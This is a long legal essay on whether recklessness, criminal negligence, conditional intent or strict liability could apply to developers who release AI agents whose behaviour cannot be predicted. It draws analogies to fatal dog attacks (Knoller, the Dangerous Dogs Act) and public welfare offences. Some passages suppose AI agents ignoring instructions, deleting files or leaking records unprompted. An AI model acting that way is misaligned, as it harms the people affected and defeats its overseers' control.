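# Recklessness and criminal negligence in releasing AI systems whose behaviour cannot be predicted

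## Recklessness, criminal negligence and unpredictable systems

Recklessness and criminal negligence are forms of mens rea, the mental state that prosecutors must prove for a given crime. They are the two forms under which people can be convicted of causing harm they did not want. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. A criminally negligent person fails to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, and that failure is a gross departure from ordinary care. Prosecutors have used both against drivers, doctors and employers, and some lawyers now ask whether they could use them against companies that develop artificial intelligence.

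Suppose a company trains an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running code or using websites. In testing, the engineers see that the agent occasionally does something harmful that nobody asked for, and they cannot predict when it will happen again or what form it will take. The company releases the agent anyway, either to customers or for internal use, and a person dies as a result. Has anyone committed a crime?

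For most offences, a developer does not seem to be criminally liable for acts of its AI agent that it could not predict. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that a crime needs both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, and that most ordinary American criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly. The developer did not know that the agent would commit the particular act, and the guide accepts that unpredictability "arguably shields" it from charges of that kind. Recklessness and negligence require less than knowledge, but how much less depends on their exact wording, which differs from country to country.

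### The four rungs of the Model Penal Code

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code gives the neatest statement of the mental states. The American Law Institute published the code in 1962 as a template, and many American states have drawn on it. The section has four levels, which UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* reproduces in full: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A driver who goes through a red light at a blind junction and kills someone can illustrate all four.

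A driver who kills someone acts purposely if the death is his "conscious object", as when he sees an enemy's car in the junction and steers into it to kill him. He acts knowingly if he is "practically certain" that his conduct will kill, whether or not he wants it to, as when he sees a crowd filling the crossing and does not brake, though he wishes the people were elsewhere.

Recklessness has more parts, and a prosecutor has to prove each of them:

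- The conduct carries a risk of the result, and the risk is substantial.
- The risk is unjustifiable.
- The defendant is aware of the risk and "consciously disregards" it.
- Disregarding it is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the defendant's situation, given the nature and purpose of the conduct and the facts the defendant knew.

The driver is reckless if he knows that the building on the corner may be hiding crossing cars and drives through anyway to save a minute. An ambulance driver with a dying patient may be justified in taking a similar risk. The code gives no figure for "substantial", and a jury has to weigh the size of the risk against the reason for taking it.

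Criminal negligence, like recklessness, requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but it does not require that the person be aware of it. Suppose the driver is reading a message on his phone and never sees the light. He is negligent because he should have been aware of the danger, and his failure to perceive it was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would have taken in his place. The requirement that the deviation be gross distinguishes criminal negligence from the everyday negligence for which a victim can sue. A driver who checks his mirror at an unlucky moment may owe compensation without having committed any crime of negligence.

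Two further rules in section 2.02 matter a good deal for developers. If a statute names no mental state, recklessness is enough, whereas negligence suffices only where the definition of the offence provides for it. And proof of a higher rung always satisfies a lower one, so a defendant cannot escape a negligence charge by showing that he saw the danger perfectly well. (Strict liability offences, for which the prosecution need prove no mental state as to at least one element, sit below the ladder altogether. Where the defendant is a company, there is also the matter of attribution, the rule by which the acts and mental states of people count as the company's.)

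### English recklessness and gross negligence

English law has a shorter definition of recklessness, which came from a case about two boys, aged 11 and 12, who set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at their trial accepted that neither boy had realised the fire might spread. The jury still convicted them of arson, because the judge was bound by an earlier decision, *Caldwell*, under which a risk was obvious if a reasonable adult would have seen it.

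In *R v G* (2003) the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed the boys' appeals and abandoned *Caldwell*. According to the summary in Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the Lords reasoned that one might fairly accuse such a defendant of "stupidity or lack of imagination", but that neither failing should expose a person to conviction for a serious crime. They made an exception for people who miss a risk because they have got themselves drunk. Prosecutors in England and Wales now apply the test in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Criminal Damage*, under which people are reckless as to a result if they are aware that it may follow and if running that risk is unreasonable on the facts they know. The test does not separately require the risk to be substantial or the deviation gross. On paper, then, an English prosecutor has slightly less to prove than an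 American one working under the code, though the driver with the phone is not reckless in either system.

In manslaughter, by contrast, English law does punish people for a danger they failed to see. In the leading case, *Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist did not notice that a patient's breathing tube had become disconnected. The House of Lords upheld his conviction on a test of gross negligence, English law's nearest equivalent in homicide to criminal negligence. Later judgments have tightened the test. According to the CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused the death. It must also have been reasonably foreseeable that the breach gave rise to a serious and obvious risk of death, and the conduct must have been "truly exceptionally bad". Albion Chambers' *When morality and the law divides*,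 a barristers' commentary on a 2020 appeal, describes a serious risk as one much more than minimal or remote, and an obvious risk as one that is present, clear and unambiguous.

The foreseeable risk must be one of death, not just serious injury. This makes English manslaughter narrower than the code's general definition of negligence, which applies to whatever result is an element of the offence. If the driver with the phone went through a red light beside a school at closing time, a jury could well find all the elements of manslaughter, although an English prosecutor would more probably charge a specific driving offence.

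Two decisions in the CPS guidance would make any case against a developer harder. In *Rudling* (2016) the Court of Appeal held that a serious risk of death is different from "an inability to eliminate a possibility". On that wording, an AI company's admission that it cannot rule out a fatal malfunction would do little to establish a serious risk of death. In *Rose* (2017) the same court quashed the conviction of an optometrist who had failed to examine a boy's eyes properly. A proper examination would have revealed the condition that killed him, but the court held that foreseeability depends on what was apparent at the time of the breach, not on what she would have known if she had done her job. Applied to software, this would mean that a company that skips a test is not treated as knowing what the test would have shown, which would create a worrying incentive to skip tests. The court did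 leave room for a conviction where someone fails to act despite clear warnings.

Other parts of the law favour the prosecution. Under *Evans* (2009), a person who has helped to create a situation that he knows, or ought to know, has become life-threatening will normally have a duty to take reasonable steps to save the person in danger. A developer that kept an agent running after it had begun to endanger people would come close to falling under that principle. The prosecution need not prove that the defendant saw the risk, but according to a judgment quoted in the CPS guidance, a jury may more readily find gross negligence if the defendant was in fact reckless. Internal warnings would be evidence that a developer knew of the risk.

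### Dolus eventualis and conscious negligence

German law, like that of many civil-law countries, has no separate category of recklessness. It has intention and negligence, and only intentional conduct is criminal unless a statute provides otherwise. The distinction between the lowest form of intention, called dolus eventualis or conditional intent, and the highest form of negligence, called conscious negligence, is therefore important. In both cases the person has seen the danger, but their attitude to it differs.

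In BGH (2020), Germany's Federal Court of Justice distinguished conditional intent to kill from conscious negligence. A person has conditional intent if he recognises death as a possible and not entirely remote consequence of his actions and approves of it, or at least resigns himself to it for the sake of his goal, even if the death is unwelcome to him. He is consciously negligent if he recognises the same possibility but does not accept it and trusts "seriously and not merely vaguely" that death will not occur.

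The facts were almost the same as in the example of the driver at the red light. Shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016, two men raced their cars down the Kurfürstendamm in Berlin. One of them, H in the judgment, saw from about 250 metres away that the next junction was red. Buildings hid the side street, and he knew that there was still traffic about and that he would see a crossing car too late to avoid it. He could have braked but accelerated instead. He was driving at 160 to 170 km/h when he hit a car that had entered on green, and its driver died at the scene. The trial court found that H had thought such a death possible and had accepted it in order to win. The Federal Court upheld his conviction for murder. It overturned that of the other driver, N, because the trial court had not shown that the two men shared a plan that extended to killing anyone.

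Under the Model Penal Code, H would be reckless because he knew of the risk and took it for the sake of a race. The German judges had to inquire further into his state of mind. The defence argued, plausibly, that a man who expects a deadly crash presumably expects to be in it, so the fact that H drove on suggested he believed there would be none. The court agreed that danger to oneself can be evidence of trust in a good outcome. But H had imagined the front of his modern car hitting the weaker side of another, and the court found that he expected only light injuries to himself in such a crash. Managers of a software company run no bodily risk from their product, so they could not use this argument, though they might point to the money and reputation they stood to lose.

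Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf (2021), in *Developments in German Criminal Law*, collect the objections to calling this murder. One is that H kept asking after the crash how it could have happened, which suggests he had not reckoned with a death. Another is that if racing through red lights amounts to intent to kill, every such race that ends harmlessly is attempted murder, a charge they think highly unlikely in practice. They also observe that the code's idea of recklessness would cover both conditional intent and conscious negligence, so a court would not have to establish the defendant's attitude, and that several German scholars have argued for a similar category for that reason. In December 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the existing case law, finding the conviction compatible with the constitutional rule that criminal law must be definite (HRRS, *2 BvR 1404/20*).

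For a developer, the German test would depend on its grounds for optimism. A company that had built safeguards, tested them and seen them work could say that it seriously trusted in a good outcome, which would be harder for a company that had merely hoped for one.

### Causation

Where a crime consists of a result, such as a death, the prosecution must prove a guilty mind and also that the defendant caused the result, both factually and legally. Factual causation usually means that the result would not have happened but for the conduct. Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code, which Open Casebook's *Appendix* reprints, starts from this test, and so did the United States Supreme Court when it interpreted a drug statute in *Burrage* (U.S. Reports, 2014). Legal causation adds a further limit, because almost everything has countless "but for" causes. Under the code, the harm in a recklessness case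 must fall within the risk of which the defendant was aware, and in a negligence case within the risk of which he should have been aware. Harm outside that risk can still count if only the victim is different, or if it is the same kind of harm and not too remote or accidental. English courts use a looser formula, under which the conduct need not be the sole or main cause as long as its contribution is more than minimal.

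Causation is harder to prove when the evidence is a probability, and claims about AI safeguards tend to be probabilities. Rasiah (2024), in *Causation in homicide*, compares two English appeals. In *Wilson* an uninsured driver doing 40 mph in a 30 mph zone killed a pedestrian who had run into the road. The speed had made death at least four times as likely, and the Court of Appeal held that a material increase in the risk was enough under the statute in question. In *Broughton* (2020) a man failed to get help for his girlfriend after she took drugs he had supplied. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90 per cent. The same court quashed the manslaughter conviction, because a one-in-ten chance that she would have died anyway meant the jury could not be sure. Rasiah criticises the decision and points to earlier medical cases in which judges left comparable evidence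 to the jury. If *Broughton* is right, and a developer leaves out a safeguard known to stop nine harmful actions in ten, the prosecution would struggle to prove that the safeguard would have stopped the action that killed someone.

### Why developers cannot bound what a system will do

Bounding a system's behaviour means stating in advance, with good reason, a limit that it will not cross. Engineers can often do this for a lift or a conventional program, because somebody wrote its rules and somebody else can check them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls machine-learning systems "under-specified", meaning that they reach their goals without an explicit set of instructions for doing so. Developers train such a system by running it on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, of which a large model may have trillions, until its outputs score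 well. Nobody writes a rule for the situations that the examples left out, and nobody can at present work one out by reading the numbers.

Testing cannot rule out rare harmful acts. Suppose engineers run *n* independent tests and see no harmful act. If the true rate of harmful acts is *p* per task, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean tests are therefore consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as high as three in ten thousand. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would do harm about 300 times a day. The true rate could be even higher, because the calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet in use, but engineers write tests for the situations they can think of.

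An agent's behaviour also changes with context: its instructions, the documents it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. A small difference at the start of a long task can therefore lead to a quite different result. Just Security distinguishes two levels of unpredictability. Models may give different outputs for the same input, and they may also show behaviours or capabilities that their creators did not expect. Interaction with other changing systems can make both worse. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) trace a similar argument to the legal writer Curtis Karnow, who attributed the problem to the interaction of a complicated machine with a complicated environment. They conclude that some but not all machine-learning systems produce harms that are unforeseeable in the legal sense.

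Developers can limit what an AI agent is able to access even when they cannot predict what it will attempt. For example, an agent that is truly disconnected from any network cannot attack a stranger's computer. A court considering whether a company took reasonable care would surely want to know which limits were available and why the company did not use them.

### Which act, how often, how bad

"Unpredictable" covers three kinds of ignorance, which bear on different parts of the legal tests. The developer of an agent that looks after a hospital's computers may not know which harmful act will occur. The agent might delete a backup, send out a patient's records or restart the wrong machine. The developer may also not know how often such things will happen, whether once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million, or how bad the worst of them could be, from a lost afternoon to a death in intensive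 care. A company can be well informed about one of these and ignorant of another. H, in Berlin, did not know which car would cross or whether any would, but he knew quite well what would happen if one did.

Ignorance of the particular act helps a defendant least. Neither the code nor *R v G* requires the defendant to have foreseen the event in detail, and H's conviction stands although he had never seen the man he killed. This ignorance matters mainly for legal causation, when the agent does something different in kind from anything the developer had in mind.

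Whether a risk is substantial depends partly on whether it is measured per task or across all the tasks a system performs. A one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error per task becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one death over a million tasks. Since the conduct at issue would be the release of the system, the larger figure seems the better measure, though courts have yet to settle the point for AI. The same reasoning goes too far when applied to knowledge. With enough tasks a death becomes practically certain, which is the code's standard for knowledge, and on that basis every car manufacturer would be killing knowingly. Recklessness is a better fit because it also depends on whether the risk was justified.

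The English and American tests differ most in how severe the risked harm must be. A developer that has seen its agent do nothing worse than delete files may well be aware of a substantial risk to property, but that does not establish the serious and obvious risk of death that the English test requires. Under *Rudling*, the developer's admission that it cannot rule out a death would not establish that risk either, though evidence of near misses involving people might.

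## Dogs that kill

In 2007 the Supreme Court of California had to decide what a person must have known to be guilty of murder when her dog kills someone. The defendant's dog had killed a neighbour, and nobody suggested that she had wanted it to. She argued that she could not possibly have anticipated the killing, a defence much like one an AI developer might offer.

### The death of Diane Whipple

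Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, were lawyers in San Francisco. Through their work they met a prisoner who was trying to run a business breeding Presa Canario dogs with a fellow inmate. According to the Supreme Court of California's opinion in *People v. Knoller*, the couple took four of the dogs from Janet Coumbs, who had been raising them for the prisoners. In 2000 they brought two of them, Bane (150 pounds) and Hera (130 pounds), to live in their sixth-floor flat.

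Knoller began receiving warnings before the dogs arrived. Coumbs told her that they had killed her sheep, and later said that Hera ought to be shot. A vet who had vaccinated the dogs wrote in a letter enclosed with his bill that they had had no training, "would be a liability in any household", and reminded him of a recent attack by large dogs in which a boy lost his arm. Knoller thanked him and said she would pass this on to her client.

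Over the next nine months there were about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. Hera bit a resident of the building on the backside. Both dogs charged a postman, who feared for his life, and on another day they came within a foot of a six-year-old boy walking to school. Bane bit Noel's finger during a dog fight, and surgeons had to put steel pins in his hand. Neighbours suggested muzzles and a trainer suggested lessons and a choke collar, but the couple ignored all this advice. Knoller admitted in a letter to the prisoner that she lacked the upper-body strength to handle Bane. In December one of the dogs bit the hand of Diane Whipple, who lived across the lobby.

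On 26 January 2001 Knoller took Bane up to the roof on a lead, without a muzzle. She said that on the way back he dragged her across the lobby towards Whipple, who was at her front door, and that Hera ran out of the flat and joined him. Whipple died of her wounds soon after reaching hospital. Knoller told the jury that she had known Bane as gentle and loving, and asked, "How can you anticipate something like that?"

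The jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, and convicted both her and Noel of involuntary manslaughter and of owning a mischievous animal that caused a death. Noel was out during the attack, and prosecutors had not charged him with murder.

### How much Knoller had to know

Murder in California requires malice, but a court can find implied malice in someone who never meant to kill. The statutory phrase, "an abandoned and malignant heart", gives juries little guidance, so judges use a formula from a 1966 case, *People v. Phillips*. The formula has a physical and a mental component, according to the Stanford archive SCOCAL's summary of a later decision. The natural consequences of the act must be dangerous to life, and the defendant must know that she is endangering someone's life and act with conscious disregard for it.

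The trial judge ordered a new trial on the murder charge. The judge called the couple's conduct "despicable" and had no doubt that Knoller knew the dogs would hurt somebody badly one day, but thought that implied malice required her to know of a high probability of death. Knoller testified that she had no idea the dog could do what he did, and the judge believed her. The California Court of Appeal reversed the new-trial order in *People v. Noel* (2005) and set a much lower standard, holding that conscious disregard of a risk of serious bodily injury was enough.

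The Supreme Court of California rejected both tests. The trial judge had borrowed from an older formula that treats a high probability of death as a feature of the act. Under that formula, a court assesses for itself how likely the conduct was to kill, and asks separately whether the defendant showed "wanton disregard for human life". The trial judge instead required Knoller to have known that the probability was high, which in effect required her to have worked out the odds. People who do dangerous things seldom do that, and the test would make those who avoided thinking about the odds the hardest to convict.

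The Court of Appeal had relied on three earlier decisions containing phrases such as "serious injury or death". The Supreme Court found that in two of them the phrase again described the act, not the defendant's state of mind. In the third, it was an offhand comment that did not fit the result of the case. The settled rule was that the defendant must be aware of engaging in conduct that "endangers the life of another—no more, and no ...".

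Suppose a man knows his terrier nips ankles, and one day a nip leads to a fatal infection. He is not a murderer under this rule, because he knew only of a risk of injury. Now suppose he knows his dog could kill, and he takes it unmuzzled through a crowded building every day, believing that the chance of a death on any one walk is about one in a thousand. If the dog kills someone, he can be guilty of murder, even though he rightly expected on each walk that nobody would die.

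The trial judge had also thought it unfair that Noel, who seemed the more culpable of the two, did not face the murder charge. The Supreme Court rejected this as a reason for a new trial. The immediate cause of the death was Knoller's own decision to take Bane unmuzzled through a building where she was likely to meet people, knowing that he was highly dangerous and that she could not control him.

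The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider under the right test, and in August 2008 a different judge, Charlotte Woolard, reinstated the jury's murder verdict. Woolard listed some of the incidents, quoted from the vet's letter and found that Knoller had acted with conscious disregard for human life (Los Angeles Times, *Verdict reinstated in fatal dog attack*). Knoller's sentence was 15 years to life, and prosecutors described the conviction as California's first for murder over a dog mauling (CBS News, *Prison For Woman Whose Dog Killed Neighbor*). The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction 3–0 (Fox News), and the state Supreme Court turned down a further appeal (Associated Press). On 12 February 2026, the parole board refused Knoller parole for another three years, according to CDCR's list of parole decisions, *HRG Results Feb 9 through Feb 13 2026* (2026).

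The two trial-court rulings are consistent, since a person can know she is endangering lives without thinking a death probable. It is still a little uncomfortable that the judge who watched Knoller testify believed her, while the judge who convicted her of murder relied on the record of incidents and warnings. A similar record would matter just as much in a prosecution of a developer, whose staff would presumably all say they expected no one to die.

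### The Dangerous Dogs Act

In England and Wales a prosecutor can convict a dog's keeper without proving anything about the keeper's mind. Section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which has the heading *Keeping dogs under proper control*, applies to dogs of every breed. If a dog is dangerously out of control, the owner commits an offence, and so does anyone else who is in charge of it at the time. If the dog injures someone, the offence is an aggravated one. The maximum sentence is six months' imprisonment where the dog hurts nobody, five years where it injures a person and 14 years where the person dies. (It is three years for injuring an assistance dog.)

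A dog counts as dangerously out of control whenever there are "grounds for reasonable apprehension" that it will hurt somebody, even if it never does. The basic offence is therefore an endangerment offence, a crime of creating a risk. The test is whether a reasonable observer would fear that the dog will hurt somebody, so it does not matter what the owner thought.

The Court of Appeal settled in December 1993 that the offence is one of strict liability, in *Regina v Bezzina, Regina v Codling, Regina v Elvin*. Bezzina's Rottweiler was off its lead when it chased and attacked a teenager. Codling had let her dog roam, and Elvin had kept his in an insecure garage. English judges normally presume that Parliament wants proof of a guilty mind. Wade explains in *The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is both Delphic and obscure* that the court held this presumption gave way because the Act dealt with public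 safety and strict liability would encourage greater vigilance. Courts have used much the same reasoning for public welfare offences concerning dangerous goods. Lord Justice Kennedy found support in section 3(2), which gives a defence to an owner who left the dog with someone he reasonably believed to be a fit and proper person. Parliament would hardly have needed that defence if careful owners were innocent anyway.

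Later defendants argued that nobody could have foreseen the bite. One had let her dog sit on the counter of a garage shop, where it bit a customer. vLex's *Karen Rafiq v Inspector Alan Folkes* reports that the Crown Court found the dog dangerously out of control although it "had shown no sign of aggression" beforehand. On appeal, the judges agreed that a bite can itself be grounds for apprehension. In *R v Gedminintaite* (2008), a Rottweiler on a lead bit a passing child, and the Court of Appeal inferred from the dog's behaviour that it was dangerously out of control.

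In *R v PY* (2019), a police dog attacked a runner while its handler was exercising it. The Court of Appeal said it was no defence that the dog had always obeyed commands and had never behaved like this before. In another case, a dog bit a postman's finger as he pushed letters through the door. According to ICLR's *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Watson* (2021), the owner could be guilty without knowing of the danger or having any reason to expect it, and any carelessness by the postman was irrelevant. Parliament worded the definition as a prediction, but the courts apply it with hindsight once a dog has bitten somebody.

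The Court of Appeal's decision in *Robinson-Pierre v R* (2013) sets a limit. Police with a search warrant broke open the front door of a house in London without warning. The owner's pit bull came down the stairs and attacked five officers, three of them at least partly in the street. The offence then applied only if the dog was in a public place, and the trial judge told the jury that it did not matter how the dog had come to be there.

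The appeal judges accepted that Parliament could create an offence that harsh but did not think it had done so here. The prosecution had to prove an act or omission by the defendant, "with or without fault", that made a more than minimal contribution to the dog's being dangerously out of control in public. They quashed the convictions because the jury had not considered this. They also thought that a properly directed jury would probably have convicted, since the owner had not tried to take hold of the dog after it escaped from the house and before it reached the street. A break-in by a third party may therefore excuse the owner for the escape, but not for failing to try to restrain the dog afterwards.

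*Robinson-Pierre* and *R v PY* are not fully consistent. In *PY* the court remarked that liability does not depend even on an ability to avoid the harm, whereas the judges in *Robinson-Pierre* thought that Parliament had the keeper's ability to control the dog very much in mind. But *PY* decided a different point, about the exemption for dogs that police officers are using for a lawful purpose, and the Court of Appeal has since applied the *Robinson-Pierre* rule.

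*Mark Twigg & Anor v R* (2026), a Court of Appeal case, arose from the death of a three-year-old boy, Daniel. His parents, Mark Twigg and Joanne Bedford, were staying on a friend's farm and looking after his guard dogs. Officers from an animal welfare charity had told them to be careful with the boy around the dogs, but they dismissed the advice. In May 2022, while Twigg was at work and Bedford was, on her account, upstairs, Daniel got into the dogs' pen and one of the dogs killed him. The gate was fastened only by a clip, which Daniel had undone before.

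The court rejected Twigg's argument that he could not have been in charge of a dog hours after leaving it with someone else. It held that two people can be in charge of a dog at once, even if one of them is somewhere else, and that the jury was entitled to treat the poorly secured gate as Twigg's omission as well as Bedford's. Twigg received two years and eight months in prison, and Bedford received three and a half years.

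Both parents had been acquitted at trial of a further charge of gross negligence manslaughter. The judgment gives no reasons for the acquittals, but the test for that offence is far stricter than anything in section 3. Under section 3, the prosecution did not have to prove that the parents had disregarded the warnings. The judge took their disregard into account at sentencing, placing Bedford at or near the top of the guideline range for medium culpability before making a large reduction for her circumstances.

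### Banned types

Parliament has restricted some types of dog regardless of how the individual dog behaves. Section 1 of the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* names the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa, and allows a minister to add other types that appear to have the characteristics of dogs bred for fighting. Nobody may breed from such a dog, and keeping one is generally an offence. West Norfolk Council notes that the XL Bully was added in 2023. The owner in *Robinson-Pierre* had pleaded guilty to possessing a prohibited dog. That conviction did not depend on who had broken down the door, and his successful appeal did not affect it.

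The Home Secretary told Parliament in 1991 that the aim was to rid the country of "the menace of these fighting dogs". According to the commentary *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2024), critics object that the Act condemns a dog even if it has never shown aggression. Animal welfare charities use the slogan "deed not breed", but the government blog post *barking up the wrong tree* (2015) reported that the police supported the bans.

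*Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2024), an article in the UK Journal of Animal Law, cites figures the BBC obtained through a freedom of information request, which show that police recorded 16,394 dangerous-dog incidents in 2018 and 21,918 in 2022. Dogs killed two people in 2019 and ten in 2022. The original breed bans and the section 3 offence had been in force for three decades by then. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them, but the rise suggests that neither the bans nor the threat of prosecution was keeping up with the danger.

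### What the law uses instead of prediction

The defendants in these cases could be criminally liable without having predicted a particular attack. The trial judge in *Knoller*, who was otherwise lenient towards the defendant, rejected the argument that she had to know, when she walked out of the door, that somebody would die that morning.

In California the dogs' history was evidence of what Knoller knew. It did not prove that she knew they could kill, because no dog had killed a person in any of the 30 or so incidents. A court needed other facts to infer that from bites and lunges, and it had them. The dogs were enormous, their breed had a history of fighting, the vet had mentioned the boy who lost his arm, and Knoller knew that she could not hold Bane. The defence called evidence of friendly encounters with the dogs. The prosecution's expert on dog behaviour answered that good behaviour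 on some occasions does not rule out violence on others, and the same could be said of an AI system that has passed most of its tests.

A warning makes it hard for a dog's keeper to say that he never noticed the danger, and if he took it in, it can turn what would otherwise be negligence into recklessness. The police sometimes put warnings into a written Dog Behaviour Contract, which can be useful evidence later, as a 2025 appeal published by the National Archives shows. The owner of a dog called Rocco had said he thought his contract lasted only six months. An officer showed him the document and recorded that the owner understood he had to keep Rocco on a lead at all times. When the owner disputed the police records at his sentencing hearing, the judge did not believe him.

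The keeper's power to restrain the animal matters in both countries. Knoller's lack of strength was no excuse, because she could have left the dog indoors or muzzled him. Her letter about her lack of strength became evidence that she knew the danger. In England, the judges in *Bezzina* said, for example, that if a child is likely to poke a dog with a stick, the owner must prevent it by using a lead or keeping the child away. In the postman's case, the court suggested a wire guard behind the letterbox. These precautions take little money or effort, and they work even when the keeper cannot predict what the dog will do.

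A legislature that thinks even this is not enough can ban certain types of dog. Such a ban applies without any history of aggression, prior warning or failure of restraint, but it also punishes the owners of harmless dogs and misses dangerous dogs of other types.

### How far an AI system is like a dog

A developer could easily be in a position like Knoller's. Its engineers may have a file of incidents and a letter from an outside tester, and may have admitted in internal messages that they cannot reliably control the system. If the file shows that the system endangers lives, the developer would not be helped by arguing that no one could have anticipated the particular death. But the comparison has several weaknesses, some of which favour the developer and others the prosecution.

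The most serious difference is that everyone knows what a dog can do. A person who has seen a large dog in a frenzy needs no expert to tell her that its bite could kill. If an AI agent has deleted files and ignored instructions, that is certainly a warning, but it is not obvious what harm to expect. A known risk to files would not support a murder charge under *Knoller* or a manslaughter charge in England. A prosecutor would need facts comparable to Bane's size and strength, such as the system's access to medical equipment, or evaluations showing that it could do something lethal.

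A second difference counts against developers. Knoller acquired fully grown, untrained dogs that someone else had raised. A developer chooses how to train its system, can test it thousands of times before release, and can retrain it if the results are bad. It therefore has far more control over how its system tends to behave than any keeper has over a dog, and far better means of finding out.

However, section 3 applies only to owners and people in charge, so it does not cover a breeder who has sold the dog and is no longer in charge of it. Whether a developer resembles the breeder or the keeper would depend on how it releases the system. In an earlier case, which the judges in *Twigg* discussed, a youth out walking a dog handed the lead to a friend, who let the dog loose and encouraged it to bite someone. The youth still counted as being in charge, partly because he could have taken the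 dog back at any time. A developer that runs its model on its own computers and rents out access is in a similar position, since it can cut a customer off. One that has published the model for anyone to download is, in effect, in the position of the breeder. If the developer and the operator are different companies, *Twigg* suggests that both could be responsible, the developer for containing the system and the operator for protecting people from it.

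Liability also depends on where the harm happens. The 1991 offence applied mainly to public places, so it did not cover the bites to the first two officers in *Robinson-Pierre*. Parliament has since extended it to any place, with an exception where the dog attacks a trespasser in a home. An AI offence that copied the current wording would apply to a system that its developer ran only inside the company, but one that copied the original wording might not.

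Bane and Hera produced about 30 incidents in nine months, a high rate for two dogs. An AI agent might produce 30 incidents in a hundred million tasks and still do more harm in a year than the dogs did in their lives. The *Knoller* test suits this situation better than the trial judge's did, because it does not require the defendant to have thought a death highly probable. Past incidents are also stronger evidence about AI models than about dogs. One Rottweiler's bite is weak evidence that another Rottweiler will bite, but copies of a model share the same trained numbers, so an incident with one is a warning about them all. A developer might reply that it has since retrained the model and that the new version behaves differently. That would be a reasonable answer only if it had tested the new version for the same fault.

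The strict liability of section 3 is the hardest part to apply to AI. It is tolerable for dog owners because a lead, a muzzle or a locked door will nearly always prevent the harm and takes little effort to use. Developers can restrain some AI systems in a similar way, for example by cutting off their access to the outside world during a test. But if an agent's whole purpose is to act on the outside world, any restraint that prevents harm may also make it useless, and an offence modelled on section 3 would then come close to a ban on releasing it. A legislature might want that for the most dangerous systems, as Parliament did for the pit bull. For other systems, the civil rule for wild animals, under which the keeper pays for the harm however careful he was, might be a better model than prison.

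## Explosives, drugs and food

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Bezzina* that a dog's owner can be guilty without being at fault followed a line of cases that began with *Queen v. Woodrow* (1846). In that case, an English dealer owed a £200 penalty for stocking adulterated tobacco, although he had not known it was adulterated. Massachusetts judges applied the same idea in the 1860s to adulterated milk and to veal from calves killed too young. Lawyers now call these crimes public welfare offences. These offences regulate dangerous goods or activities and require little or no proof of fault.

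The penalties were small, which made the idea easier to accept. An English judge wrote in 1889 that there was "nothing that need shock any mind" in a small fine for unwittingly doing something harmful. The early cases that Justice Clarence Thomas cited in *Staples v. United States* (1994) almost all involved fines or short jail terms, and some American judges of the period doubted that prison was compatible with so little proof. During the twentieth century Congress set much longer sentences for some of these offences, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how far the old reasoning applied.

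### Drug sellers

In 1914 Congress made it a crime to sell opium or coca products without an official order form. Prosecutors charged a man named Balint and others with selling derivatives of both without the form. The trial court dismissed the indictment after the defendants objected that it did not accuse them of knowing what the drugs were.

In *United States v. Balint* (1922), Chief Justice William Taft, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, reinstated the indictment against the drug sellers. Nobody appeared to argue for the defendants. Taft reasoned that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing innocent sellers against the danger to innocent buyers, and had chosen to protect the buyers. A seller therefore had to find out "at his peril" whether the law covered his goods. Taft also took into account that sellers had the opportunity to find out, and that prosecutors would have trouble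 proving what a seller knew. The offence carried up to five years in prison, but the Court had no sentence to review because the appeal concerned only the indictment. The justices in *Staples* later read the decision a little more narrowly, as requiring that a seller at least know he is selling drugs, but not that they are narcotics within the statute.

The next case extended this reasoning to a company's president. Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Two shipments were misbranded and one was adulterated. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, of a misdemeanour on all three counts. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). It held that he could be convicted without knowing anything about the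 shipments because he had a "responsible share" in the business process that led to them. The Court reasoned that a person in that position at least has the chance to learn the rules, while the public cannot protect itself.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the opinion, declined to say which employees have such a share and left that to "the good sense of prosecutors", judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that there was no evidence of any personal guilt and that only Congress could make an officer criminally liable for a shipment he did not know about.

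### Grenades and acid

The defendants in *United States v. Freed* (1971) were charged with possessing hand grenades that were not registered to them, an offence under the National Firearms Act that carried up to ten years in prison. The trial judge dismissed the charges because the indictment did not allege a guilty mind. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the dismissal, again in a case where no one had been sentenced. It held that the prosecution did not have to prove that the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered, since "one would hardly be surprised to learn" that possessing hand grenades is not an innocent act.

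*Freed* is often described as a strict liability case, and by the usual definition it is, but only for one element of the offence. In his concurring opinion, Justice William Brennan divided the offence into three elements: the defendants possessed certain items, the items were grenades, and the grenades were unregistered. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendants knew the first two, but not the third. A man who thought he was carrying a box of plumbing parts would be innocent, but if he knew he had grenades, he would be guilty even if he assumed they were registered.

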